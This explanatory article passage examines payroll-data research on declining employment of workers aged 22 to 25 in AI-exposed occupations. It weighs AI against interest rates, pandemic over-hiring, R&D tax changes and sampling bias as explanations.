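The best data on junior staff come from ADP, which handles payroll for many American employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these data to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

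Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed groups therefore ended with 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start).

Older workers had no comparable shortfall. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

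The 19% is a different measure from Semafor's 20%, which probably comes from an earlier version of the same research. Semafor's figure is the fall from a peak in employment among young software developers. The 19% is a gap between groups of young workers, and it covers all exposed occupations, including customer service. Semafor also wrote of "employment rates", but the study counts jobs. A 20% fall in the number of young developers on these payrolls doesn't mean that 20% of young developers are out of work, because some may have found jobs at other firms or in other occupations.

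The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers, not because they dismissed them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and this drop was at least as large in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Suppose a software shop has four developers aged 22 to 25, and each year one turns 26 and a new graduate replaces them. If the shop stops hiring graduates, it has three young developers a year later, a fall of 25%, although nobody has lost a job.

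#### Why juniors might be affected first

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge that people can write down and teach than knowledge that comes from experience. An agent can write Python, as a new graduate at the shop can, but a colleague with ten years there also knows which parts of the refund system break when someone changes them. That colleague may become more productive with an agent to write the code.

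The data are consistent with this idea but don't prove it. The researchers used records of how people work with Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks to AI from those in which they mostly work on tasks with it. Employment fell for young workers where handing over tasks was common, and rose slightly for workers over 40 where working together was common. If the way people use AI caused these changes, the move from code completion to coding agents is bad for junior programmers, because engineers hand whole tasks to agents.

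### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

At about the same time, American interest rates began to rise (in March 2022), more people were working from home, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The researchers checked how much of the gap could be explained by some of these changes affecting occupations differently. The table shows how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations changed relative to the least exposed fifth, in a sample of firms that goes back to 2018. The intervals come from the published standard errors.

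| Adjusted for | Difference by June 2026 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 percentage points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make no difference in this test. Its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on software companies that rely on borrowed money or investors. But the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), by the same researchers, had already argued that rates were a poor explanation for the drop in entry-level hiring.

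Adjusting for education makes the most difference, halving the estimate and leaving an interval that includes zero. This is hard to interpret because jobs that need a degree are also the ones AI can help with most. If AI replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. But if graduates who studied during the pandemic were less well prepared, the adjustment is right, and the larger estimate includes an effect that AI didn't cause.

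Over-hiring explains some of the fall since 2020, but apparently not the part since November 2022. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, but relative employment kept falling for more than three years, which a simple correction for over-hiring would not explain.

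The tax explanation concerns software more directly. From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research and development, including software development, in the year they spent it. That made programmers more expensive to employ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that their result hardly changes when they exclude computer occupations, and is only slightly smaller when they exclude technology firms. This is good reason to think the tax change doesn't explain the general pattern among young workers, but it doesn't help explain what happened to programmers, because the test excludes them. Taxes and over-hiring could have reduced junior programming jobs while AI reduced junior jobs in customer service.

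The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and people in exposed jobs. In a big government survey, the equivalent gap between 2022 and 2024 was only 2 percentage points, against 13 in the payroll data, and the true gap could have been zero. The results are much closer in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. Most software companies are in those sectors, so the payroll figures may be a better guide for programmers than for young workers in general. Some of the missing jobs may also have moved to small new companies that the sample leaves out.

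### A decline that began before coding agents

The gap had reached 15% by July 2025, months before the improvement in coding agents that Brockman dated to December. It grew to 19% over the next 11 months, no faster than before. The agents he was describing can't have reduced the hiring of young workers in those first years, unless employers were already holding back in expectation of them. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* led with a decline of 16%, and an earlier version with 13%, but the researchers calculated those figures differently from the 19%, so the three don't form a series.

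Half a year is also a short time for agents to affect hiring, and the 19% is not specific to programmers. Chen and Stratton studied software firms and found no significant change in employment after the firms adopted agents, though their data can't rule out a fall of up to 13.8% in engineering jobs. The two studies are compatible because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so even a 19% shortfall among them would reduce total employment by less than 2%.

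Allwork.Space's *New Survey Finds More Than Half Of Graduates Are Underemployed* (2025) reported that entry-level jobs in software had dropped from 43% to 28%, which is consistent with the payroll data. But if these are shares of all software jobs, the drop could have happened without any entry-level jobs disappearing. For example, a company with 43 junior and 57 senior posts would reach about 28% by keeping the 43 junior posts and increasing the senior posts to 111.

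The weakness also extends well beyond programming. *Rough time for office workers* (2026), by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, describes American job losses since late 2022 in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. Employment in these industries had grown steadily in the 2010s, and their output was still growing. The institute attributes the losses to companies correcting their over-hiring during the pandemic, streamlining their operations and automating more of the work, partly with AI. The losses began at about the time ChatGPT came out, so AI can hardly have caused the first of them.

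The cause of the drop in junior hiring may matter more to employers than to graduates looking for a first programming job. If companies had over-hired, junior hiring should recover as they grow. If AI is replacing the work that juniors used to do, each company can save money by hiring only experienced engineers, but those engineers learned their job by doing that work. A company that stops training beginners then has to hire future code reviewers trained by other companies, which have the same reason to stop training them.
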